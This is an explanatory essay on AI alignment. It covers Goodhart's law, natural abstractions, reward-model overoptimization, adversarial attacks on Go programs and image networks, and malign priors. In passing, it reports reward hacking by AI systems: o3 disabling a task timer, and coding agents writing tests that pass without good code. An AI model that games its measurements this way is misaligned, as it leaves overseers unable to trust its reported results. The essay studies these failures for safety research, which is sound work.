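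The same reasoning shows how much selection a typical-case match can support. If the disagreement set has a probability of 0.001, an AI that picks at random from the top 10% of options will land in it at most 1% of the time. For the top 1%, the limit rises to 10%, and for the top 0.1%, every pick could be in the disagreement set. In the example of Carol's coin, the general bound allowed an error rate of up to 6%, so even an AI that chose from the top 6% of options could be wrong every time.

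*Privacy Without Regret* reaches a similar conclusion about a softer version of best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring option but not always the highest. If the errors are normally distributed, the amount by which the chosen option's score exceeds its true value approaches a fixed limit as n grows.

Quantilization needs a trusted distribution and an estimate of its average error, and it isn't obvious where either would come from. Demski and Garrabrant also worry that developers would be tempted to keep reducing f, since each reduction would seem to improve the results until the AI failed, possibly without warning. A quantilizing AI that improved itself or built a successor would also have no special reason to make the new system quantilize.

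## Experiments on concepts that agree on ordinary inputs and differ on optimised ones

Nobody can yet test the extremal argument on human values, because nobody can write those values down and check an AI's verdicts against them. But researchers can test parts of the argument on things that networks already represent, such as photographs, spoken words, board positions and the quality of a written answer. Some studies compare networks on ordinary inputs to test whether their concepts agree in typical cases. Others use an optimiser to search for inputs on which a network goes wrong, which is closer to selection.

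### Agreement on ordinary photographs and captions

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. This is closely related to Wentworth's convergence claim.

To compare a vision network with a language model, they gave the vision network about a thousand Wikipedia images and gave the language model the captions. For each image and its caption, they listed the ten nearest neighbours according to each network. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that appear on both lists, so a score of 1 means that the lists are always identical.

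Better language models matched vision networks more closely. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks also resembled each other more. But the score for vision and language reached only 0.16, which means the networks shared 1.6 out of ten neighbours on average, while two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

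"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. One of the paper's examples bears directly on human concepts, because colour representations learned only from text place colours roughly as far apart as people perceive them to be.

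These scores are an imperfect test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two networks could hold exactly the same information but arrange it differently. Each would then determine the other's concepts, but the score would still be low. A high score is only an average over ordinary inputs.

Later work has made the convergence look narrower. With only a thousand items available, two networks may pick the same neighbour because neither has a better option. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with much larger collections. For one vision network and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Given a photograph of a car, the vision network might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the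 collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. The networks seem to share broad categories but organise the items within them differently.

Part of this gap comes from the captions, which rarely mention a car's pose. Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100–250 words. Pairs of vision networks, or of language models, agreed much more in the large collections, where they still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours. That is probably the fairer comparison for a person and an AI who observe the same world, but about half of the neighbours still differ. Hard selection makes these finer differences matter more, because the leading candidates will often all belong to the right broad category.

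Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether the trend had continued. Recent models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched the vision network more closely. The trend partly continued on two older benchmarks that are closer to plain text prediction.

Some of the original evidence was also an artefact of measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that several common measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to search. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings of inputs, recorded the scores that chance alone produced, and counted only the excess over those scores. Convergence in the overall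 layout of the representations largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, but agreement about how far apart they are did not.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this distinction between neighbours and distances matters more than the one between local and overall layout. For each network, the researchers linked all the samples into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then compared which pairs were linked. More capable networks also agreed more about these links, so some convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The agreement weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too, but the stricter settings penalise small differences heavily. On the middle of three settings, a shared link whose lengths differ by 1% counts for only 37% of its full weight.

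Agreement about which items are neighbours may be enough to sort them into kinds. Choosing the best item also requires a scale for comparing them, and the evidence that networks converge on distances is much weaker than the evidence that they converge on neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by all the criteria on which they match, instead of by a single verdict. It argues that the training procedure and the objective determine which criteria separately trained models will reliably meet.

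Shared training data also explains some of the similarity. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) held the size of the dataset, the task and the architecture constant, and found that models became more similar as their training data overlapped more. It suggests that representations vary more on unfamiliar inputs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found the reverse for models of molecules and materials. On unfamiliar structures, almost all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same incomplete information. Agreement outside the reference distribution is therefore weak evidence that either party is right. (These inputs were only unfamiliar, and no optimiser had selected them.)

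There is also some evidence that vision networks converge with people. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compared vision networks with brain scans of people looking at the same photographs. Networks that generalised better tended to resemble both the other networks and the human brain responses more closely. The photographs were natural images, so this supports a match on typical inputs.

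### Images that a network recognises and people do not

A network can respond to photographs much as the brain does and still assign familiar classes to images that people can't recognise. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built such images, which they call model metamers, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations at one stage as it processed a natural image, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced almost the same activations at that stage. Later stages depend only on those activations, so the network classified the altered noise as it had classified the natural image.

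People then sorted these images into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. If a network ignored only the differences that people also ignore, people should have recognised its metamers. They often recognised metamers matched at early stages, but recognition declined at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. The wrong answers had no detectable pattern. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, including four of the eleven best at predicting brain responses on a benchmark at the time. Two networks trained to recognise speech gave a similar result when people picked a word from 793 possibilities. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) has since extended the method to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points and the links between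 them.

Feather and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The activations matched closely, so the optimiser hadn't failed. Networks trained without category labels did little better, as did networks trained to rely less on texture.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer on images slightly changed to fool it, helped more. The metamers of every vision network trained this way became easier for people to recognise, whereas training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But metamers from the late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images, even though having only 16 options makes guessing easier.

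A network's resistance to adversarial attacks was a poor measure of how human its concepts were. Across a larger set of adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two other networks resisted attacks about equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. A developer who had removed a known weakness could therefore still have a network that groups photographs with noise.

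These experiments support the premise that an optimiser can reach states on which two concepts disagree, but they don't test whether those states score highest. A metamer gets about the same response from the network as the photograph it imitates, so an AI choosing by that response would have no particular reason to prefer the metamer unless it were easier to make, as with the fake diamonds.

The metamers are also evidence about whether networks converge. When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, and that comparing several networks might filter it out. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tried this by optimising each image against several networks, switching between them every few steps. Metamers from the late layers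 of single networks were still unrecognisable, but those optimised against several networks could look natural and recognisable with a suitable optimisation method.

This is probably the most encouraging result here for natural abstractions, because the part of a concept that several learners share seems to hold up better under optimisation than any one learner's version. That advantage depends on the learners making different mistakes, so the models of molecules, which lacked the same information about unfamiliar structures, would be poor checks on one another.

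### When nobody disputes the target

The board game Go has an exact target, winning, which avoids the objection that "what people would recognise" is vague. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. The trained program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the trained program. Its most effective method was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo's learned evaluation treated as safe until it was too late to save them.

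KataGo had learned from an enormous number of games whose winners were known with certainty. Its evaluation was excellent on the positions that strong players reach, but badly wrong on some positions that players rarely have a reason to create. The evaluation was too high where it disagreed with the true outcome, since KataGo chose moves that its evaluation favoured and lost. But an opponent searched for these errors, so the result is weaker evidence about what happens when a program optimises against its own evaluation without an adversary.

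*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: training Go programs on positions built to show the attack, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different kind of network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers, most of whose successful strategies were variations on the same ring. Go should be a favourable case for defenders, because the rules are fixed and defenders can generate as many examples as their computing resources allow. Evidently, retraining on known disagreements corrected those cases more readily than the underlying concept.

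### Selection against a learned reward

The experiment closest to the extremal argument is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao and colleagues used an optimiser to select text by a learned score and measured how the target changed. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, replaced the human raters and served as the target V. The proxies U were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. The labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, so they contained no errors from careless or biased raters.

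Gao and colleagues then selected answers by their proxy scores, either by taking the best of n or by reinforcement learning, which changes the model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They measured how far the selected answers had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and fitted two curves for the gain in gold score:

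- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how much selection helps at first, and β how strongly the gains later turn into losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If it peaked at n = 30, for example, all the gains would be gone at around n = 46,000. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

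Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than chance. A larger model producing the answers didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, though the paper compared only two sizes. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, and worked much like stopping early. The paper warns that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

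They also assigned their results to the four variants of Goodhart's law. They thought regressional Goodhart explained why the gold score initially rises more slowly than the proxy score. With normally distributed, independent errors, it could never make the gold score fall, so they attributed the fall, and with it β, mostly to extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. For example, if informative answers tend to be both long and good, a proxy might reward length, and selecting for length would give longer answers that are no better. They expected no adversarial Goodhart because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy.

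This division is an interpretation of the curves, since the experiment did not vary the mechanisms separately. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that errors with a different distribution could also make the gold score fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct examples of this in which errors are larger for worse states. The curves show that hard selection eventually did harm, but they are weaker evidence of why.

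Gao and colleagues' calculation about repeated training is useful for anyone hoping to correct an AI's concept as training proceeds. Suppose developers divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round, and the peak of the reinforcement learning curve moves k times as far out. Fresh labels help because each new proxy learns from the kind of answers that selection has just produced. They don't reduce losses already included in α, such as regressional ones. The formula must fail at some number of rounds, but Gao and colleagues don't know which.

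Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing the premises about selection together, because the optimiser pursued the proxy and ended up with answers that scored worse on the target. However, the gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3-family networks, so their errors may be more alike than those of a person and an AI. The gold model also only approximated human judgment, and the experiment couldn't measure the further gap between that judgment and what people want.

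GPT-3 is also very old by 2026 standards, and the newer evidence is more scattered and mixed. In the 2026 robot-control experiments, harder selection still favoured overrated candidates, but Kwa and colleagues' search of the Starling reward model found no extreme scores to exploit. The assumption about manipulation is now the weakest. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might break down once models could interfere with the measurement itself, as o3 did when it disabled the timer in METR's programming task.

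### The missing experiment

The networks in these studies learned whatever concepts helped with their training task, and nobody checked whether those concepts satisfied mediation and redundancy, the conditions for a natural latent. A defender of natural abstractions can therefore say that the metamers and the ring attack exploited concepts that were never natural. But without an independent check of whether a concept is natural, the same defence could excuse any failure.

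In a better test, experimenters would choose a concept that two separately trained networks can each read from any part of a scene, and confirm that it meets both conditions in ordinary scenes. They would then use an optimiser to find the scenes that one network scores highest, and check whether the other network and a group of people agree with those scores. They could repeat this with larger networks and with adversarially trained ones. The gap might well narrow, because larger proxies had a smaller β and adversarial training made metamers more recognisable. The experimenters would also have to strengthen the optimiser, because even if the gap shrank under a fixed amount of selection, it could still ruin the choices of an AI that searches much harder.

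## Causal Goodhart: acting on the signs of a thing instead of the thing

In most of these experiments, an optimiser searched for inputs that would make a network produce a certain output. An AI that acts on the world can also raise its proxy by changing whatever the proxy depends on, and this leads to causal Goodhart when the proxy is only a sign of the target. A fever raises the reading on a thermometer, so low readings go with good health, but dipping the thermometer in cold water doesn't make the patient healthier. Sometimes the proxy and the target are correlated because they share a cause. A barometer falls before a storm because low pressure causes both, so pushing the needle back up won't prevent the storm.

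Scott Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem goes away when someone only looks for cases where the proxy is already high, instead of making it high. In the standard model from regressional Goodhart, the score is the sum of the target, with variance 1, and an independent error, with variance 0.25. If someone finds a state with a score of 3, its expected target value is 2.4, but if they force an ordinary state's score up to 3, its expected target value stays at 0.

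When Garrabrant posted his taxonomy in 2017, he couldn't think of a good AI example, because most AI systems did not act in environments where the problem would arise. Coding agents have since provided one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) are a symptom of good code, not a cause. Tests usually accompany careful development, but a language model told to add tests can write passing ones without developing the code carefully.

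Learning from one's own actions may help. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart’s Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton gave two standard kinds of learner a simple problem with a misleading correlation. The correlation misled the off-policy learner, which can learn from behaviour other than its current behaviour, but not the on-policy learner, which learns from what it is currently doing.

### Where the decision-maker intervenes

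Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three kinds, which differ in where the decision-maker intervenes:

- *Shared cause.* One arrow runs from a third variable, X, to the target and another runs from X to the proxy. The decision-maker sets X. For example, a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, which affects their scores on two different tests.
- *Intermediary.* A chain of arrows runs from the target to X and from X to the proxy. The decision-maker sets X. If a pupil's knowledge determines her answers and the answers determine her score, giving her the answers raises the score without adding to her knowledge.
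- *Metric manipulation.* The decision-maker sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. It no longer matters which arrows used to lead to it.

Intervening on a shared cause can still improve the target. Suppose the shared cause, X, has a variance of 1, and the target and the proxy each equal X plus an independent error with a variance of 0.25. Their correlation is 0.8. If the teacher raises X to the same high level for every pupil, the target rises too, but the correlation falls to zero and the proxy becomes useless for choosing among the pupils. In the other two cases, the intervention raises the proxy but not the target.

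Causal Goodhart can occur without a false belief. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be accurate, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind there. The remedy is to model the windmills' effects too. People who misunderstand the causes but only select, rather than intervene, can also lose out, though *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* classifies those losses as regressional or extremal.

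### Heating the region with the thermometer

Redundancy means that each part of a system is enough to work out the concept, so every part is a sign of the concept. This helps an observer, but it also gives an AI many places to intervene. Wentworth and Lorell state their conditions for a single given distribution and describe their gas as being at equilibrium in a fixed container. They don't discuss interventions, so the argument that follows extends their work.

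Suppose a sealed box of gas at 300 K has ten equal regions, with a thermometer in one of them. While the gas is undisturbed, that region is as good a guide to the box's temperature as any other. An AI is then asked to raise the box's temperature to 310 K, and it judges its success by the thermometer. Heating only the region around the thermometer takes about a tenth of the energy of heating the whole box, so the AI will do that if it has any reason to save energy. The thermometer then reads 310 K, but the other nine regions are still at 300 K and the average is 301 K.

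Whether this breaks redundancy depends on what people know about the heater. If it always adds 10 K, anyone who knows this can subtract 10 K from the heated region's reading, so every region still reveals the original temperature. But suppose the heater is equally likely to add any of eight different whole numbers of degrees, and the original temperature could have been anywhere in a much wider range. A reading from the heated region then leaves about 3 bits of uncertainty about the original temperature, up from almost none.

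Mediation is harder to break. If the heater's setting has nothing to do with the gas, the regions are still independent given the original temperature. But if the AI adjusts the heater in response to small fluctuations in another region, the two regions become linked in a way the temperature doesn't explain, and mediation fails too.

So the conditions that made temperature natural applied to a gas that nobody was heating unevenly. They return if the AI switches the heater off, because the heat spreads until the whole box is at about 301 K. To keep the reading high permanently, the AI therefore has to keep the gas out of equilibrium.

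Redundancy also offers some protection. If the AI judged its success by all ten regions, it would have to heat all ten, which is the same as heating the box. Faking every sign of a natural concept may often be as hard as producing the real thing. However, a concept learned from undisturbed gas need not depend on every region, since one was always enough. And if a single computer collects all ten readings, the AI can change them all there without heating anything.

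Adding heated boxes to the reference distribution wouldn't repair the concept. The original temperature isn't natural in boxes with unpredictable heaters, so by the theorem in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* it can't stay natural as the proportion of heated boxes changes. This failure could still serve as a warning, at least for interventions the developers had thought of.

Researchers who study causal abstraction impose the missing condition directly. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) defines a coarse description as *interventionally consistent* if intervening on the detailed system and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then making the equivalent intervention in the coarse description. In a description that has only one temperature, heating every region by 10 K meets this condition,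 because it has the same result as setting that temperature to 310 K. Heating one region has no equivalent in that description.

It can be hard to decide what counts as equivalent. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) notes that changing the temperature may affect the particles differently depending on the type of radiator. The paper avoids the difficulty by treating its abstractions as artificial summaries and defining what it means to intervene on them. That isn't possible for a concept people already have, such as happiness. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that one natural way of matching actions to interventions is circular. Roughly, if an action counts as "setting the temperature" only when its results fit the model, no action could show that the model was wrong.

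### Valuing the temperature and not the reading

An AI that wanted the gas itself to be warm, and knew that gas warms thermometers more than thermometers warm gas, would have no reason to heat only the region around the thermometer. It would predict that this plan would produce a reading of 310 K but leave most of the box at 300 K, and would count the plan as a failure. This is the best reply to the argument about the gas, and it works even if the signs stop being reliable, as long as the AI correctly predicts the variable it cares about.

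Wentworth had argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values have this form. He models a person as an agent who has a causal model of the world and tries to maximise expected utility. Most of the model's variables are latent, and the person's utility depends on the true values of those variables, not on the person's estimates of them. People want others to be happy, which is different from wanting to see smiling faces, and they can care about strangers whose lives they will never hear about.

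In one of his examples, an AI could end up with the signs instead because it asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People rank a world lower if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice a genocide that no picture shows, so the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would help only if they could predict the results. They often can't, and some actions may not fit into their understanding of the world at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern one.

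The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another mind's model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model. Some of these variables correspond to nothing. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but an AI can't make ghosts happy if they don't exist. If the AI uses the person's model, it may make bad predictions, but if it uses its own model, the things the person values may not be defined in it.

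Natural latents are a partial answer, because they give conditions under which a variable in a person's model must also be present in the AI's model. But a matching variable only makes it possible to point the AI's goal at the right thing. The theorems also may not cover some of what people value. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell commented that people often care about things that typical sensor readings don't even approximately determine. A stranger's private suffering might be an example.

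### Where causal knowledge comes from

Capable agents will probably learn a lot about causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and chooses well after any of a large set of changes to its environment, such as fixing or shifting the value of a variable. The paper proves that for almost all such problems, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its success. If the choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors shrink with the agent's losses. For example, a doctor who can move to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment, and still make good decisions without trial and error, must know roughly how that treatment affects diseases and symptoms.

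*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that can pursue many goals, rather than agents that can cope with many environments.

Richens and Everitt point out that when two variables are correlated, their joint distribution generally doesn't reveal which causes the other without further assumptions. An observer with complete statistics on room temperatures and thermometer readings, but no record of anyone interfering with either, might not be able to tell whether warming a thermometer would warm the room. Two agents who agree on every observation, as Alice and Bob do in the natural latent theorems, could therefore still disagree about what their actions would do.

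Richens and Everitt's proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence anything else that affects its success, which is true of a forecaster but not of an AI with a heater. They expected the result to extend to agents that act on their environment, and Ceriscioli and Mohan published an extension to such cases in 2025.

Standard world models, which are networks trained to predict what will happen next, don't explicitly make their latent variables follow a causal graph. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds a component that does, and reports more consistent answers about what would have happened under different circumstances. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can recover causal abstractions from detailed systems that meet certain conditions. One condition is that each high-level factor has some low-level variables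 that only it influences, and some that influence only it. It isn't clear that concepts such as welfare meet this condition.

It is also unclear how much such methods would weaken Goodhart's law. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, argues that a learner unaware of the causal structure behind its data can end up with a proxy misaligned with the true goal. This suggests that causal knowledge is useful, but doesn't show that it would be enough.

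### Knowing the causes and still valuing the sign

Causal knowledge doesn't determine which variable an AI values. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes an AI that reports the weather from a station's measurements. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. If the AI's success depends on the real wind, because someone checks its answers against another station, a capable AI that learns of the fault will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. If its success depends on matching the gauge, it will use the same knowledge to report no wind.

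Training may not distinguish between these two goals. Friedl and colleagues consider an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the AI could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These reports differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. They prove that if a training method doesn't favor any of the AIs that are fully capable on the training cases over the others, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that is fully capable on those cases will predict the evaluator.

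Their proofs assume that the AI's model has the same variables as the world, and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously. Natural abstractions are supposed to provide roughly this, so the ambiguity about goals would remain even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were completely right.

But "may produce" is much weaker than "will produce". Real training methods favour some goals over others, and they might favour the correctness of the code over the engineer's opinion if correctness were the simpler concept. Wentworth's 2020 account of alignment by default relies on the same hope and has the same weakness, which is that human approval is probably a natural concept too. The result also covers only methods that depend on the AI's behaviour. Developers who could look inside the AI and find the right variable might be able to attach the goal to it directly.

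Causal knowledge makes the problem worse if the AI values the thermometer reading, because the AI can then find the easiest way to change it. An AI that values the temperature but believes that readings cause it might heat the same region by mistake, though it would have a reason to correct that belief if it checked the rest of the box. Causal Goodhart disappears only if the AI values the temperature and knows what causes what, and agreeing with people about undisturbed boxes doesn't guarantee either condition.

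Even then, the AI needs a concept that still applies while it is acting, and people and the AI may never have agreed on what counts as the temperature of an unevenly heated box.

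## Adversarial Goodhart: other agents who know what is being valued

An AI can corrupt its own evidence by heating only the region around its thermometer, and other agents can corrupt the evidence too. In Garrabrant's model of adversarial Goodhart, one agent optimises a proxy U for a target V, while another agent has a different goal, W. V and W depend on the same resources, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. If the second agent knows about U, it has an incentive to make high values of U coincide with high values of W, which stops them from coinciding with high values of V. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

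Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple formal version in which the proxy is again the target plus an error, U = V + X, and the other agent has its own goal, W. The agent moves first and favours states where the product of W and X is high, which means W and X are either both high or both low. This alone doesn't seem to raise W on average. But when the decision-maker selects for a high U, the states it picks mostly have a high X, and therefore a high W.

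Suppose V, W and X are independent and normal with an average of 0, V and W have a variance of 1, and X has a variance of 0.25. The agent removes every state where W and X have opposite signs. W is positive in only half of the remaining states, but it is positive in about 96% of those that score 4. If a better concept reduces the variance of X to 0.01, this falls to about 65%. With an exact concept and perfect knowledge of the state, X is always zero and the agent has nothing to work with. (The decision-maker in this example gets as much V as before. People lose out only if V and W compete, as Garrabrant assumes.)

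The other agent might be a person who deals with the AI, part of a hypothesis that the AI is considering, or the AI itself. A more accurate concept helps much more in some of these cases than in others.

### People who know what the AI rewards

*Strategic Classification* (2015) uses a game to model how people respond to a rule that judges them. A "jury" publishes a rule for sorting people into two classes, and a "contestant" then changes whatever features the rule uses. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of loan applicants who hold several credit cards to satisfy a bank's rule, although the cards have nothing to do with whether they will repay.

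Some of the ways agents respond to being measured are welcome. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes features that affect the outcome from features that merely correlate with it. A student who studies harder to get into a school becomes a better candidate, so the school has no reason to discourage the extra studying.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, prove that a rule that uses only causes of the outcome can eliminate all errors, under some strong assumptions. Suppose some people will repay a loan if they earn at least $30,000, while others need $40,000, and the bank can't tell which are which. It lends only to people who earn $40,000. If everyone can earn up to $10,000 more by making an effort, applicants between the two figures will do so, and all of them will then repay. The people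 the bank still refuses earn less than $30,000 and would have defaulted. The bank therefore makes no mistakes, even if applicants can raise their incomes further. If the rule also counted education, which might only be correlated with repayment, people could put their effort into a diploma instead. The drawback is that the bank deliberately demands more income than some applicants need, so someone who would have repaid on $32,000 has to earn another $8,000.

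An exact concept of value would offer something similar, because people could raise the AI's score only by bringing about what the AI values. But the proof assumes that the bank knows what applicants really earn, whereas a real bank looks at payslips, which people can forge. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies people who can choose between improvement, which is reliable, and manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail. People close to the threshold manipulate, while those further away improve if the effort is small enough. If improvement takes a great deal of effort, everyone who responds at all manipulates.

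An AI with an exact concept of value would be in the same position as the bank. Nobody could exploit the concept, but the AI would still have to judge cases from evidence, and X includes its mistakes about what the evidence shows. A better concept wouldn't make the evidence harder to fake, but redundancy might. Similarly, an AI judged by all ten regions of the gas would have to heat all ten.

An exact concept is more useful against cobra effects, where the decision-maker's own incentive creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant model an incentive as adding the decision-maker's metric to whatever the agent already wanted. If the British could have paid for a fall in the number of live cobras rather than for dead cobras, breeding cobras would have earned nothing.

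### Whether a shared concept can be secret

Garrabrant's one practical defence is to keep the proxy secret, for example by not telling employees which metrics their employer uses to evaluate them. He doubts this would work against a superintelligent adversary. Secrecy can also fail against ordinary people. *Strategic Classification*, in a passage quoted by Ghalme and colleagues, warns that information about a rule may leak and that outsiders can often work the rule out from its decisions. In Germany, a crowdsourced project collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score.

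Secrecy can also backfire when people have a fairly good idea of the rule. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose honest score is at least 50, and all applicants can inflate their scores by up to 10 points. The bank sets the bar at 60. If it publishes the bar, exactly the right people reach it. If it keeps the bar secret and applicants believe it is 59, people with honest scores between 50 and 59 inflate them only to 59, and people between 59 and 60 don't inflate theirs at all. The bank then refuses every good applicant whose honest score is below 60, a ten-point range, because applicants misjudged the bar by one point.

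Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error the price of opacity. They show that it can be large even when people's estimate of the rule is wrong about very few cases, because people who change their features to pass tend to end up right next to the boundary. The price of opacity can also be negative, which means that secrecy sometimes reduces error.

Garrabrant doesn't connect secrecy with natural abstractions, but an AI seems less able to rely on secrecy the more natural the concept it values. If every capable mind converges on that concept, an adversary can work out what the AI values from its own version of the concept, without a leak.

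If the AI's concept exactly matches the human one, losing secrecy hardly matters, because the concept itself gives an adversary nothing to exploit. Adversaries could still fake the evidence, though the AI could hide how it checks, just as examiners publish the syllabus but not the questions. If the match is only close, losing secrecy is more serious, because an adversary who understands both concepts can look for cases where they differ.

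### Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

Garrabrant also considers adversaries inside the process that searches for a plan. If someone who wants to go to Mars runs a complicated search, an adversary within it might propose building a superintelligence that would get them there but also kill them. He tentatively suggests choosing a very simple proxy, such as reaching Mars as fast as possible, and optimising so hard that any plan with a harmful addition like this loses to one without it. He stresses that this is not a good plan, because the fastest rocket might accelerate too hard for its passengers to survive, which would be a case of extremal Goodhart.

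Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, raised a related objection to Wentworth's *Alignment By Default*, which suggested that an AI might learn human values from noisy ratings by using concepts it already had. Kosoy agreed that natural abstractions could reduce the data needed to learn values. But she argued that they can't reduce it to zero and do little to exclude *malign hypotheses*, which are explanations of the data that contain an agent with its own goals. The agent makes accurate predictions until a false one would get it something it wants. In Garrabrant's terms, having predicted well so far is a proxy for the target of predicting well forever.

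The argument that an explanation of the data could contain an agent is usually made about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning that considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many of these programs contain agents who will try to influence the learner's predictions and will be able to.

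*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes one such program, a simple hypothetical universe called Adversaria whose inhabitants simulate other worlds and interfere with the simulations after important decisions. To predict what it will observe, a learner needs the laws of physics and a description of where in the universe its sensors are. Picking out one robot on one planet takes a lot of information. But the inhabitants of Adversaria would simulate only places where somebody makes decisions, so the hypothesis that the learner is in one of their simulations needs less information to locate the sensors.

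The post's author used to reject the argument and now thinks it isn't obviously flawed, but still guesses that Solomonoff induction is not malign in practice. Adversaria would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, have a lot of computing power and care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also loses probability over time. Any real system could only approximate Solomonoff induction, and the argument may not apply to the approximation.

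Wentworth partly agreed with Kosoy but saw good reasons not to worry much. A malign hypothesis starts with limited influence and loses some with every false prediction, so in the long run it has none left. If it gives the true outcome a probability of one in 1,000 and its rivals are almost certain of that outcome, its weight relative to theirs falls by a factor of about 1,000. Wentworth grants that this reasoning can fail when the learner's predictions affect the world it predicts, but he expects the problem to go away once researchers have a better theory of learners that are part of their own environment.

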